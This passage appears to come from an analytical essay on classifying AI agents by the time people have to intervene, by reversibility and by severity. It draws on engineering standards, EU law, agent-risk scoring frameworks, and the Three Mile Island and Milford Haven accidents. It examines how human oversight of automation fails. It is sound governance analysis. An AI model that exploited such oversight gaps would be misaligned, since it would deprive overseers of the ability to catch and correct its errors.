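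A third complaint was that SPAR-H's factors for available time and stress overlap. SPAR-H counts time pressure as stress, although a shortage of time usually causes it. An earlier study had found that analysts' ratings of the two factors were correlated, at 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for actions. An analyst who raises both ratings because the operators are in a hurry may be counting one problem twice. Laumann and Rasmussen's proposals were unfinished, and they had not yet settled how many minutes belong to each level.

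Estimates of how often people fail to diagnose a problem differ enough to change how someone would classify an agent. When people have two-thirds of the time they need, the failure rate is 10 per cent according to SPAR-H and 50 per cent according to Laumann and Rasmussen. The 2022 formula gives 93 per cent, with the median as the time needed and a spread of 0.28. Part of the gap may come from the formula's assumption that people don't speed up when time is short.

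A company using SPAR-H could treat a long undo period as almost complete protection. The 2022 method doesn't allow this, because Pc remains however much time people have. Laumann and Rasmussen's criticism supports the more cautious 2022 method, though how crews perform in real accidents and simulators is a better test.

### Standards that already count time

Engineers in other industries already classify systems partly by whether anyone can intervene. One example is MIL-STD-882E, the US military's 2012 standard for system safety. The version in force, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), includes amendments known as Change 1. *MIL STD 882E System Safety*, from the US defence purchasing reference site AcqNotes, notes that programmes must also use the standard to assess risks from AI and autonomous weapons.

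For most equipment, the standard combines the severity of an accident with its probability. Nobody can estimate the probability of a software failure from past records in the same way, since each program is largely unique. The standard therefore replaces probability with five categories of control. In the 2012 wording, the categories and severity together give an index from 1, which demands the most checking, to 5, which demands none:

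| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no possibility of planned detection and intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or shows information that calls for immediate action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
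| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no accident depends on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

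At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2, they can leave out the code analysis.

This standard counts software as "autonomous" only if nobody and nothing can step in to prevent an accident. A program that makes every decision alone goes into category 2 if it leaves time for an independent mechanism to catch its mistakes. The standard's use of "autonomous" therefore fits a classification based on time to intervene. A 2018 presentation to the NDIA, the US defence industry's association, showed the difference as a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that lead to an accident. In category 1, a software failure is enough to cause an accident, while in category 2 the safety mechanism must also have too little time to respond.

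The standard classifies systems only partly by time. Category 2 includes displays that warn an operator to act at once, and the definition of these displays assumes that the operator has no more time than the response takes. The category can therefore include both systems that leave time to spare and systems that leave none. Moving a system from category 1 to category 2 changes its index only if the potential accident is critical. If the accident would be catastrophic, developers must do the most thorough checking even when there is time to intervene. The categories may change, since slides from a 2024 NDIA conference describe a working group that was reviewing and updating the standard's requirements.

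*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the military standard for giving little detail on how to reduce a risk once someone has rated it, and recommends borrowing from the car industry's ISO 26262, which covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction. The rules for classifying these hazards are in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), and ISO was still drafting the next edition in March 2026. Engineers rate each hazardous event on how badly it could injure someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and whether people could avoid the harm. The last of these is called controllability. As a guide, a hazard is in class C1 if at least 99 per cent of people could avoid harm, C2 if at least 90 per cent could, and C3 if fewer could.

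The three ratings together determine a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. For a malfunction that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation, C1 leads to level B, C2 to level C and C3 to level D. The same fault can therefore require stricter engineering just because drivers have less chance of dealing with it.

Controllability corresponds only roughly to 1 − P in the nuclear formula, because it depends on strength and skill as well as time. In the worked example, engineers with 15 minutes fail 12 per cent of the time, which would put the mistake in C3. Engineers with 20 minutes fail 5.6 per cent of the time, which would put it in C2. More time would never move it into C1, because 5 per cent of engineers err however long they have.

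Under the standard, controllability covers the actions of other people as well as the driver. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper from the car-parts maker Protean Electric, quotes the requirement to estimate controllability "by the driver or other persons potentially at risk", so a pedestrian's ability to jump out of the way counts. For automated vehicles, the trade magazine *Autonomous Vehicle International* describes controllability as the ability of a driver or passenger to override the automation and avoid injury.

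A study by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, applied ISO 26262 to systems that keep a car in the centre of its lane. One hazard it identified, at levels 2 and 3 of driving automation, was handing control back to the driver without enough time for the transition. The hazard may not apply at levels 4 and 5, because nobody expects the driver to take over. A late warning is then no longer a problem, but there is also no driver who might have corrected a mistake. If the passengers have no controls, only the car's backup systems and the people around it can prevent harm.

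Designers can also make intervention easier. The NHTSA study describes systems that limit how hard the automation can turn the steering wheel, so that the driver can overpower it. But the limit may also leave the system unable to manage sharp bends.

### Using time to set the autonomy level

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) comes closest to turning all this into a rule for AI. Besides consequence, reversibility and time-criticality, its five criteria for limiting autonomy include whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could influence the action. Reversibility matters most of the five, on the ground that it "converts an error into a cost". In simplified form, the rule is:

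| Highest autonomy allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Full: people learn afterwards, if at all | The undo is automatic and fast, the consequence is low, an independent check is strong and attackers have little influence |
| Bounded: the system acts within limits that a person has set, and a person can halt it | The action is easy to undo or an independent check is strong, and there is too little time for review; or the action misses just one condition for full autonomy |
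| Approved: a person approves each action | The consequence is high or the action is hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review |
| Advisory: a person decides and acts | Independent checks are weak, and the consequence or the influence of attackers is high |

The paper's example of cutting a suspect server off from the network shows the effect of reversibility most clearly. A system may do this by itself if the company has tested an automatic way to restore the server. Otherwise a person must approve it. The action and the software's ability to carry it out are the same in both cases. Similarly, a testing tool may attack an isolated copy of a system within preset limits, but it needs approval for each live target.

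This rule allows a system more autonomy when the window is short because the window is the time available before the action, not after it. When someone is stealing data from a server, waiting an hour for approval helps the thief, while an unnecessary disconnection is easy to reverse. It is therefore sensible to disconnect the server immediately and review the decision later. Under the paper's approach, a system may not take an action that can neither wait for approval nor stay within preset limits.

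The rule defines time-criticality incorrectly, which could lead someone to apply it backwards. The definition divides the decision window by the review time, so a 2-minute window and a 10-minute review give a ratio of 0.2. But the table of rules calls time-criticality "high" when the window is shorter than the review, which is when the ratio is low. Someone who followed the definition literally would require approval when nobody has time to give it. The examples show that the table has the intended meaning, and dividing the review time by the window would make the definition match it.

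The paper describes bounded autonomy as covering only reversible actions, but the table also allows irreversible actions that have a strong independent check. This makes it unclear whether the level includes a permanent action that a reliable program has checked, such as deleting files past their legal retention date. On a time-based view, the check lowers the chance of a wrong deletion but doesn't give anyone more time to correct one.

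The paper also proposes ways to check whether reviewers really have enough time. A company would compare the median review time with the decision window, track the length of the approval queue, and run drills to see how long a halt takes. Reviewers who can't finish within the window would not count as oversight, even if a policy requires their approval. These are good tests, but nobody has yet tried the framework as a whole. Each company would also choose its own thresholds, so two companies could follow the framework faithfully and still classify the same action differently.

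One advantage of such a rule is that it frees some very autonomous systems from needless controls. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a 2025 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which AI systems searched software for security flaws without human help. They found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, and judges accepted patches for 68 per cent of those. An autonomy scale would put these systems in its top class, but a search of an isolated copy harms nobody when it goes wrong, and a company can release a patch to a few machines first and withdraw it automatically if tests fail.

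### The objection about severity

A critic can reply that the time available to intervene doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be. Classifying by time alone would make an agent that sends a customer an email with a spelling mistake look more dangerous than one that slowly corrupts a hospital's records, because the email leaves no time to intervene and the corruption might leave weeks.

The objection is right about classifying by time alone. Expected harm depends on more than the chance of a successful correction:

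expected harm = number of wrong actions × chance that people fail to correct each one × severity

Time affects the middle term. Both engineering standards and the rule in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* combine time with a measure of consequence, and a sensible time-based scheme for AI agents would have to do the same. Time is most useful for distinguishing between agents that could do similar damage, such as the two payment agents that leave 20 minutes and 5 minutes for intervention.

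A company can also use severity to set how much time it requires. With a spread of 0.28 and a fixed time available, keeping the chance of running out of time below 10 per cent requires a margin of about 1.4, below 1 per cent about 1.9, and below 0.1 per cent about 2.4. The company might accept 1.4 for an agent that reschedules meetings but require 2.4 for one that pays salaries.

Classifying by time is also practical when nobody knows what harm to expect. An engineer can find out that a database keeps deleted records for thirty days without knowing what anyone would have used them for. This partly answers defenders of autonomy levels, who object that people cannot estimate when an unforeseen harm will become irreversible. The answer covers only an agent's direct effects on systems the company controls, because restoring a record cannot undo treatment that a doctor has already given a patient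 without it.

For the worst outcomes, ample time to intervene isn't enough. If people make mistakes in 5 per cent of corrections even with time to spare, one in twenty disasters will go ahead whether they have an hour or a week. A company that can tolerate only one in a thousand has to reduce those errors or prevent the agent from taking the wrong action. Until it does, the agent belongs in a high-risk class however long people have to intervene.

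## The case for classifying by consequence, or by several factors at once

If some outcomes are so bad that an agent belongs in a high-risk class however long people have to intervene, a classification could rest on outcomes alone. Suppose a dental clinic's agent sends a patient a reminder with the wrong date, which nobody can unsend, while a housing office's agent misreads a tenant's income and schedules her rent support to stop in six weeks. The patient only wastes a trip, but the tenant may lose her home if staff miss the mistake. Classifying by consequence puts the housing agent in the higher class, even though staff have six weeks to correct its mistake.

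European law largely works this way. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that the legal duties attached to an agent depend on the field it works in, its actions in the outside world and whose rights those actions affect. Its internal design matters much less, since most agents are language models that call tools. An agent that screens CVs and ranks applicants is high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties are lighter for an agent that answers customers and pays refunds, unless it also feeds into decisions such as whether someone gets credit.

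A company usually knows what it will use an agent for before release, and a faster model doesn't change who could get hurt. But classifying agents by use puts all CV-screening agents in the same class, whether they reject applicants within seconds or hold each rejection for a week so that a recruiter can check it. Nannini and colleagues point out that a draft European standard requires companies to consider a system's autonomy later, when they identify its risks.

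### Eleven criteria in the AI Act

The AI Act contains a list of high-risk uses. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 7*, the European Commission can add a use if it falls within an area already on the list and poses at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already there. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify how it works in practice, and the rules for listed uses take effect on 2 December 2027. To judge the risk, the Commission must consider eleven criteria:

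| Point | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| a | The system's intended purpose |
| b | How widely people use it, or are likely to |
| c | What data it processes, and how much |
| d | How autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override a decision that may cause harm |
| e | Harm it has already caused, or serious concerns about harm |
| f | How severe the harm could be, and how many people or which groups it could affect |
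| g | Whether people can realistically opt out of the outcome |
| h | Whether those at risk are vulnerable or have little power against the system's user |
| i | How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome |
| j | The likely benefits |
| k | Whether other EU law already offers redress or prevents the harm |

Autonomy and reversibility are separate criteria here. Point (d) also pairs autonomy with the possibility of a human override, but it doesn't mention how much time the person has.

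Point (i) has less effect than it first appears to, because the Act rules out treating any outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible, and a use can join the list only if it poses a risk of those harms. The answer to point (i) is therefore fixed in advance for the harms that matter most to the decision. A wrongful refusal of benefits counts as not easily reversible whether an office corrects it the next morning or lets it stand for a year. A company can't argue that a harmful system is low-risk because victims can appeal afterwards, though it could still argue that an error its staff fix before it affects anyone has harmed nobody.

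The Act does not weight the criteria, so officials have to decide how much autonomy matters compared with, for example, the number of people at risk.

The EU also has a code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission, developers of the most advanced models can use its safety and security chapter to meet their duties on systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from those models. An appendix to that chapter lists six features that contribute to systemic risk, including speed and irreversibility. A risk has "high velocity" if it can materialise so quickly that safeguards may not keep up. It is difficult to reverse if repairing the damage would take extraordinary effort, money or time. The other four are that the risk grows with a model's capabilities, that it grows with the model's reach, that it can set off further risks,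 and that a few people or events can do disproportionate damage.

The code lists autonomy among the sources of risk, not as one of the six. It appears there both as a model capability and as a result of limited human oversight. The code therefore treats autonomy as a possible cause of harm, while speed and irreversibility describe the harm itself. Someone can accept that autonomy causes accidents without using it to measure how bad they are.

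The code's reporting deadlines show that irreversibility isn't decisive either. A developer must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, but has ten days to report a death, which is also irreversible. The shorter deadline may reflect how far the damage from a failed power grid can spread while people wait.

### Keeping the factors apart

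In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much the agent can change its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (the range of tasks it can handle). They combine these into an "agentic profile" for each of four systems, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless cars. Rating efficacy separately can show why a driverless car's mistake can kill someone, while AlphaGo's worst mistake loses a game.

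A profile only describes an agent, so it doesn't determine which of two agents needs stricter safeguards. It also has no dimension for reversibility or time, so the two payment agents in the previous section could have the same profile.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, include reversibility. They study agents in regulated settings such as public offices, and use two scales. Their autonomy scale is adapted from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five user roles and covers who directs and approves the work. Their agency scale covers what the agent can see and change:

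| Agency level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work only with the text it receives | Summarise a document |
| 2 | Use safe tools with no access to outside systems | Flag missing fields in a form |
| 3 | Read outside sources | Search a database of court cases |
| 4 | Make outside changes that cost little to undo | Create a pending note for a caseworker to amend |
| 5 | Make outside changes that are costly to undo | Submit a final filing or pay someone |

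On this view, an action's reversibility doesn't depend on who authorises it. The two scales can therefore correctly describe both the assistant that drafts wire transfers and the read-only agent from the first section, whereas a single autonomy scale could not.

Safin and Balta also argue that the two scales constrain each other. More autonomy leaves people fewer chances to correct mistakes, so an agent with high autonomy should have less agency. For example, an agent that scans new laws and writes briefings can work alone, while one that sends formal notices should act only when an official tells it to. A company can also hold an agent's changes as pending instead of committing them immediately, which lowers its agency and may make more autonomy acceptable. Someone who classifies by time would recommend the same measure, because a pending change gives people time to catch a mistake.

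But the agency scale has gaps. Level 5 includes both a five-euro payment and a final legal filing, so it indicates little about severity. A level 3 agent can't alter records, but it might reveal a secret by typing it into a search engine. Safin and Balta illustrate their trade-off with sketched curves and two worked examples, without assuming a formal relationship between the scales.

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, also tells organisations that an agent's risk depends on several factors, including the scope of its actions, their reversibility and its autonomy. Experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 similarly recommended that people make decisions at set points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and that companies relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether an agent that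 takes irreversible actions under close supervision ranks as riskier than one that takes reversible actions on its own.

### A formula that grades the reviewer's delay

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, answer that question with a formula for banks and other financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. Each tool adds 0.5 to the tool score if it reads internal data, 1 if it reads external data, 2.5 if it makes changes that people can reverse and 5 if it makes changes they can't. The tool score is capped at 20, so R can't exceed 38. An agent goes into the top tier if R is 28.5 or above, the middle tier if R is at least 15.2 but below 28.5, and the lowest tier if R is below 15.2.

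The cap helps keep an agent from ranking high just because it has many tools. One agent in the example inventory has 60 tools but only reads and indexes documents. If the formula simply added every tool's points to impact times autonomy, it would score 32 and rank near the top. With the cap and the weights, it scores 9.2.

The autonomy grades mostly record when, if ever, a person reviews an action:

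| Grade | Human review |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person approves every action |
| 2 | A person may intervene, and the action goes ahead after a timeout |
| 3 | A person reviews logs of the actions daily |
| 4 | A person sees exceptions, but nobody reviews routine actions |
| 5 | Nobody reviews individual actions |

These grades partly measure notice delay, but the formula doesn't compare that delay with a deadline, and the length of the timeout doesn't affect the score.

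Suppose two companies each have a payment agent with an impact of 7 and two tools for wire transfers, which the paper classes as irreversible. The first company gives its staff ten seconds to veto each payment, after which the money can't be recovered. The second company's staff check the log only once a day, but their bank will return any payment for three days after it is made.

| | Ten-second veto | Daily review |
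|---|---|---|
| Autonomy grade | 2 | 3 |
| Tool score | 10 | 10 |
| R | 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 10 = 12.4 | 0.6 × 21 + 0.4 × 10 = 16.6 |
| Tier | Lowest | Middle |
| Time left to recover a payment after review | None | At least two days |

The formula puts the agent with the better safeguard in the higher tier. An assessor could object that the second company's transfers are reversible and give them 2.5 points each. Its agent would then score 14.6 and join the other agent in the lowest tier, but its score would still be higher.

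Irreversibility generally has little effect on R. Replacing a reversible tool with an irreversible one adds just 1 point, while one step up in autonomy adds 4.2 points at an impact of 7. If a person approves every action, an agent with an impact of 9 and the maximum tool score still lands in the lowest tier, at 13.4, which is reasonable only when the approver reads what they approve.

The formula also counts autonomy twice in the worst cases. Narayanan and Nagaraj's benchmark for an impact of 10 is direct access to a trading or credit system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", so a missing approval step raises both the impact and autonomy scores. They tested their framework in a simulation of 17 invented agents, examining how one agent's failure affects the agents that depend on it and whether monitoring detects changes in an agent's reasoning. They didn't test whether agents in higher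 tiers do more harm.

### Adding scores or taking the worst one

Any scheme with several factors needs a rule for combining them. Three invented systems show how these rules differ, with each factor scored from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk). The first is an agent that sets the dose on a patient's drug pump after a nurse approves it. The second writes and posts a company's marketing, with moderate risk on every factor. The third is the dental clinic's reminder agent.

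| Factor | Drug pump | Marketing | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Difficulty of undoing | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| People affected at once | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Connected systems | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Sum** | **9** | **10** | **7** |
| **Worst score** | **3** | **2** | **3** |

Adding the scores makes the marketing agent look riskier than the drug pump, because the pump's low scores for autonomy, people and systems offset the chance of a fatal overdose. Multiplying them is even worse here, giving 9 for the pump and 32 for the marketing agent. Multiplication makes sense for real quantities, such as the number of errors and the cost of each, but a score of 2 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a score of 1.

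Taking the worst score puts the drug pump above the marketing agent, but it also puts a dental reminder with the wrong date in the same class as a fatal overdose, because no one can undo either.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* classifies an agent by its worst score on twelve dimensions, including autonomy and reversibility, each rated from 1 to 3. A single 3 puts an agent in the top tier, as does working at the highest autonomy level. For example, a typical decision-support system averages 1.42 but goes into the top tier because it may handle regulated data. None of the dimensions measures the time available to intervene. The closest, "temporal coupling", concerns whether one action leads to others.

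The framework also uses averages, which are meant to separate the low and medium tiers, but they never change the result. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or higher, and a single 2 is already enough for the medium tier.

With this many dimensions, the top tier fills up quickly. If an agent had a 10 per cent chance of scoring 3 on each dimension, independently of the others, its chance of getting at least one 3 would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, which would lower that figure, but four of the framework's seven example types still land in the top tier and none in the lowest. The paper responds to the complaint that this is too strict by arguing that low scores elsewhere shouldn't offset a serious risk, and that finding the risk early gives developers time to add safeguards. This is a good reason not to average the scores,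 but it doesn't help a company with limited staff decide which of its many top-tier agents to check first.

Worst-score rules also depend heavily on each individual score. The framework describes transaction agents as able to carry out financial actions, and its rubric gives full authority to execute transactions a 3. Yet its example transaction agent scores 1 for reversibility and 1 for authority, the score for agents that can only read or advise, so it is placed in the medium tier. Correcting the authority score to 3 would move the agent to the top tier.

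A lookup table can avoid these problems by putting severity first. In the military standard described in the previous section, a negligible accident never gets one of the three strictest ratings, even if nobody can intervene. A table like this would put the invented reminder agent in a low class and the invented drug pump in a high one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also sets conditions on combinations of factors instead of adding them up.

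Starting with severity is risky because a wrong estimate can hide the other factors. The reminder agent is harmless if it can only send dates, but if it can also read patients' records, it might send a diagnosis to the wrong person, and its severity score of 1 would be wrong. This is a strong argument for limiting what agents with many tools can access before grading them.

### Reversibility and time to irreversibility

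If reversibility is just another name for time, a scheme that scores both would count the same thing twice.

There is a good case that reversibility and the time available for intervention are the same thing. People call an action irreversible when there is almost no time to undo it, and reversible when there is plenty. A label such as "partly reversible" often leaves out a deadline. For example, a deleted record can be restored only while the database keeps a copy. On this view, companies should replace the label with the number of minutes or days left to undo the action, so they know how quickly staff have to respond.

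One argument for treating the time to irreversibility separately from the work of undoing an action is that two actions can have the same deadline but take different amounts of work to undo. Suppose two mistakes both become permanent after 24 hours, and staff notice both immediately. Undoing the first takes one click, while undoing the second takes 48 hours of phoning customers. The time to irreversibility is the same, but the second mistake has a time margin of only 0.5 (24 hours available divided by 48 hours needed).

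Reversal may also be incomplete, as when the engineer restored the deleted accounts but not the morning's failed orders. No measure of time accounts for the harm that remains. This may also be why the AI Act does not count harm to health or rights as easily reversible.

The code of practice lists speed separately because it raises a different issue. A faulty update can take a website down in seconds, and engineers can restore it an hour later. By contrast, the corruption of hospital records described in the previous section builds up slowly but becomes permanent once the last clean backup is gone. People have almost no time to prevent the website outage but plenty of time to end it, so measuring only the time to irreversibility would miss the hour of lost service.

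A scheme can avoid counting reversibility twice by dividing it between the time margin and severity. The time margin covers the deadline for a reversal and the time the reversal takes. Severity covers the harm that would remain after a successful reversal and any harm people suffer while they wait for it. A separate reversibility score is still useful when nobody has measured the times, but a company that has measured them shouldn't add one.

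## Whether more time leads to successful intervention: control rooms

More time to intervene does not help if the people responsible spend it on the wrong problem. Control rooms provide evidence of how people use this time. Operators have supervised automatic machinery in power stations and refineries for decades, and after serious accidents investigators have worked out what the operators did, sometimes to the second.

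### The case against relying on supervisors

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the sceptics' case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote about plants where a computer does the routine work and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate these plants because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the hardest part of the job, the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate.

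People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft collection of evidence by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra for the US nuclear regulator, describes a later experiment. Participants supervised several uncrewed vehicles for four hours but had work to do for only 2 to 10 per cent of that time. They gave the screen their full attention for 32 per cent of the session and partial attention for 22 per cent. They were turned away or busy with something else for the other 46 per cent. The participants were students, so licensed operators might do better.

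An operator who does notice a fault may be out of practice, since skills fade without use, and may know little about the current state of the plant. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring the automation doesn't have that understanding when the alarm sounds, so the time needed to intervene includes the time needed to develop it.

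Bainbridge thinks a supervisor cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules if the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too big to control, which uses up the time available for intervention before anyone knows about the fault.

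Later research supports this. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) found that the complacency described in the first section appears when other tasks compete for people's attention. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot do what the policies require. Green also argued that requiring human oversight can make a faulty algorithm look legitimate, and that agencies should produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues are more hopeful about oversight, but they also warn that a bad design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

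Extra time should help with those of these problems that slow people down, but it does little when a problem keeps people from noticing the fault at all. Two well-documented accidents help to show the difference.

### Three Mile Island

At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as its designers intended, but it then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The President's Commission that investigated the accident gives this sequence:

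| Time from the start | What happened in the plant | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | The reactor shut down automatically | They began their trained response, as about 100 alarms came on within minutes |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should have closed but stuck open | They assumed it had closed, because a light showed that its power was off |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons a minute | They saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor |
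| 4 to 5 minutes | The level went on rising | They stopped one pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 5 to 6 minutes | Water in the reactor began to boil | They started draining water off |
| 10 minutes | An alarm signalled water at the bottom of the reactor building | They did not connect it with the valve |
| 73 to 100 minutes | The main cooling pumps shook as steam passed through them | They switched off all four |
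| About 2 hours | At least a few fuel rods had ruptured | Managers were arriving |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The leak through the relief valve ended | Someone closed the backup valve |

The crew judged how much water the reactor held by the level in the pressurizer. Once the water boiled, steam pushed it out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The crew had been trained never to let the system fill completely, so they cut the water supply.

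Other instruments showed the leak. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the valve's drain pipe indicated that the valve was open, and the pipe reached 285°F. But a small leak had kept the pipe near 200°F for some time before the accident, and the shift supervisor thought the high reading came from heat left over from the valve's brief opening.

For the fuel, the time to irreversibility was about 120 minutes. The notice delay was a matter of seconds, because everyone in the room knew at once that something was wrong. The crew therefore had almost two hours, and they took 142 minutes:

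time margin = 120 ÷ 142 ≈ 0.85

Closing the backup valve was the easy part. Nearly all of the 142 minutes went on diagnosis.

Another crew had solved the same problem much faster. In September 1977, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The President's Commission reports that operators there shut the backup valve after about 20 minutes. At that speed, the Three Mile Island crew would have had a margin of 6. The comparison is rough because Davis-Besse was running at 9 per cent of full power and Three Mile Island at 97 per cent. The Davis-Besse operators had also interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because they too trusted the rising level. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated but disregarded several warnings that operators needed clearer instructions for such an event.

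A margin of 6 would put the accident well toward the safe end of any classification based on time alone. The NRC's formula for human error allows for a wrong diagnosis, but it treats the deadline as set by the plant. At Three Mile Island, the crew's misdiagnosis brought the deadline forward as well as increasing the time they needed. If they had left the emergency pumps running, the accident would have been little more than an inconvenience to the company.

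Time did help in one way, by allowing other people to arrive. One operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the backup valve, although accounts differ about whose idea it was. Someone who has not spent two hours acting on a wrong diagnosis may find it easier to question. But the plant's superintendent of technical support, who arrived 45 minutes into the accident, saw a high water level together with low pressure and was as puzzled as the crew.

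The operators followed their training, which was wrong for the situation. A crew that departed from it might have left the pumps on. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though training, procedures and automation would rarely succeed without it.

### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. For about five hours afterwards, liquid flowed into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. The liquid overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas and could not handle so much liquid. A pipe broke, and the explosion that followed damaged part of the site and left 26 people with minor injuries.

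HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists what went wrong. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. The screens gave operators no overview of the process, so it was harder to see that more was going into a vessel than was coming out. The company had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences.

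Here the time to irreversibility was about five hours, and the notice delay was again short because the storm's effects were obvious. Nobody found the shut valve in time, but staff could have prevented the explosion without finding it. HSE also lists attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Shutting it down would have stopped the flow whatever the cause of the trouble, and would have given staff time to look for the valve.

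Stopping the refinery unit at Milford Haven would have removed the need for a quick diagnosis. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the reactor shut itself down within seconds but still needed cooling, because radioactive material in the fuel kept producing heat. The time required at Milford Haven therefore depends on the remedy. A repair that kept the unit running turned out to require more than five hours. A shutdown required only enough time to decide on it and carry it out, and the managers and operators had most of a morning to do so.

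Towards the end, the operators could make little use of the time they had. In the last eleven minutes they faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If one person had given each alarm ten seconds, this would have taken 46 minutes. An average over the five hours would hide this, so anyone who measures a time margin has to establish when during that period people could still think. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, concluded that a plant should have no more alarms than its operator can effectively monitor, and that each alarm should have a documented response.

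Both crews also had false information about one valve. At Three Mile Island, the light showed whether the valve had power, but the crew thought it showed whether the valve was closed. AI agents can create the same confusion. A log entry reading "backup complete" may record only that the agent gave the command. People could study that entry for an hour without learning whether the backup worked, but they would find out in a minute by opening the backup.

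### How long trained crews take

Accidents are a biased sample because they leave out the crews who intervened successfully. Measured response times are less biased. The best set covers steam generator tube ruptures, in which a tube carrying radioactive water from the reactor breaks and leaks into the steam side of the plant. The crew has to work out which generator is leaking and isolate it. Xing and colleagues compare real ruptures with simulated ones, including those in a benchmark study at Halden in Norway that tested analysts' predictions against what crews did.

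| Ruptures | Crews or events | Mean time to isolate the leak | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, with large leaks | 6 | 18.5 minutes | 5.5 |
| Korean simulator, first plant type | 23 | 19.8 minutes | 3.0 |
| Korean simulator, second plant type | 6 | 13.8 minutes | 3.6 |
| US simulator, simple version | 3 | 19.0 minutes | 3.5 |
| Halden simulator, simple version | 14 | 15.9 minutes | 3.6 |
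| US simulator, complicated version | 3 | 22.9 minutes | 11.0 |
| Halden simulator, complicated version | 14 | 26.9 minutes | 6.4 |

The simple cases agree well, even though they come from different countries and decades. Simulated crews took about as long as real ones, which is some reason to trust simulator results. The spread is also modest. For a lognormal distribution,

spread = √ln(1 + (standard deviation ÷ mean)²)

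which gives between 0.15 and 0.29 for the simple cases. The figure of 0.28 that the NRC recommends is near the top of that range, so it looks like a sound choice for trained crews with a familiar problem.

In the complicated version at Halden, a steam pipe broke at almost the same moment as the tube, and the radiation readings that would normally reveal the leak were missing. Crews took 69 per cent longer on average than in the simple version. If crews had 25 minutes, a lognormal curve fitted to the Halden figures gives a 2 per cent chance of running out of time in the simple version and a 58 per cent chance in the complicated one. A company that timed its staff in easy drills could therefore put a system in a low-risk class even though staff would fail in more than half of the hard cases.

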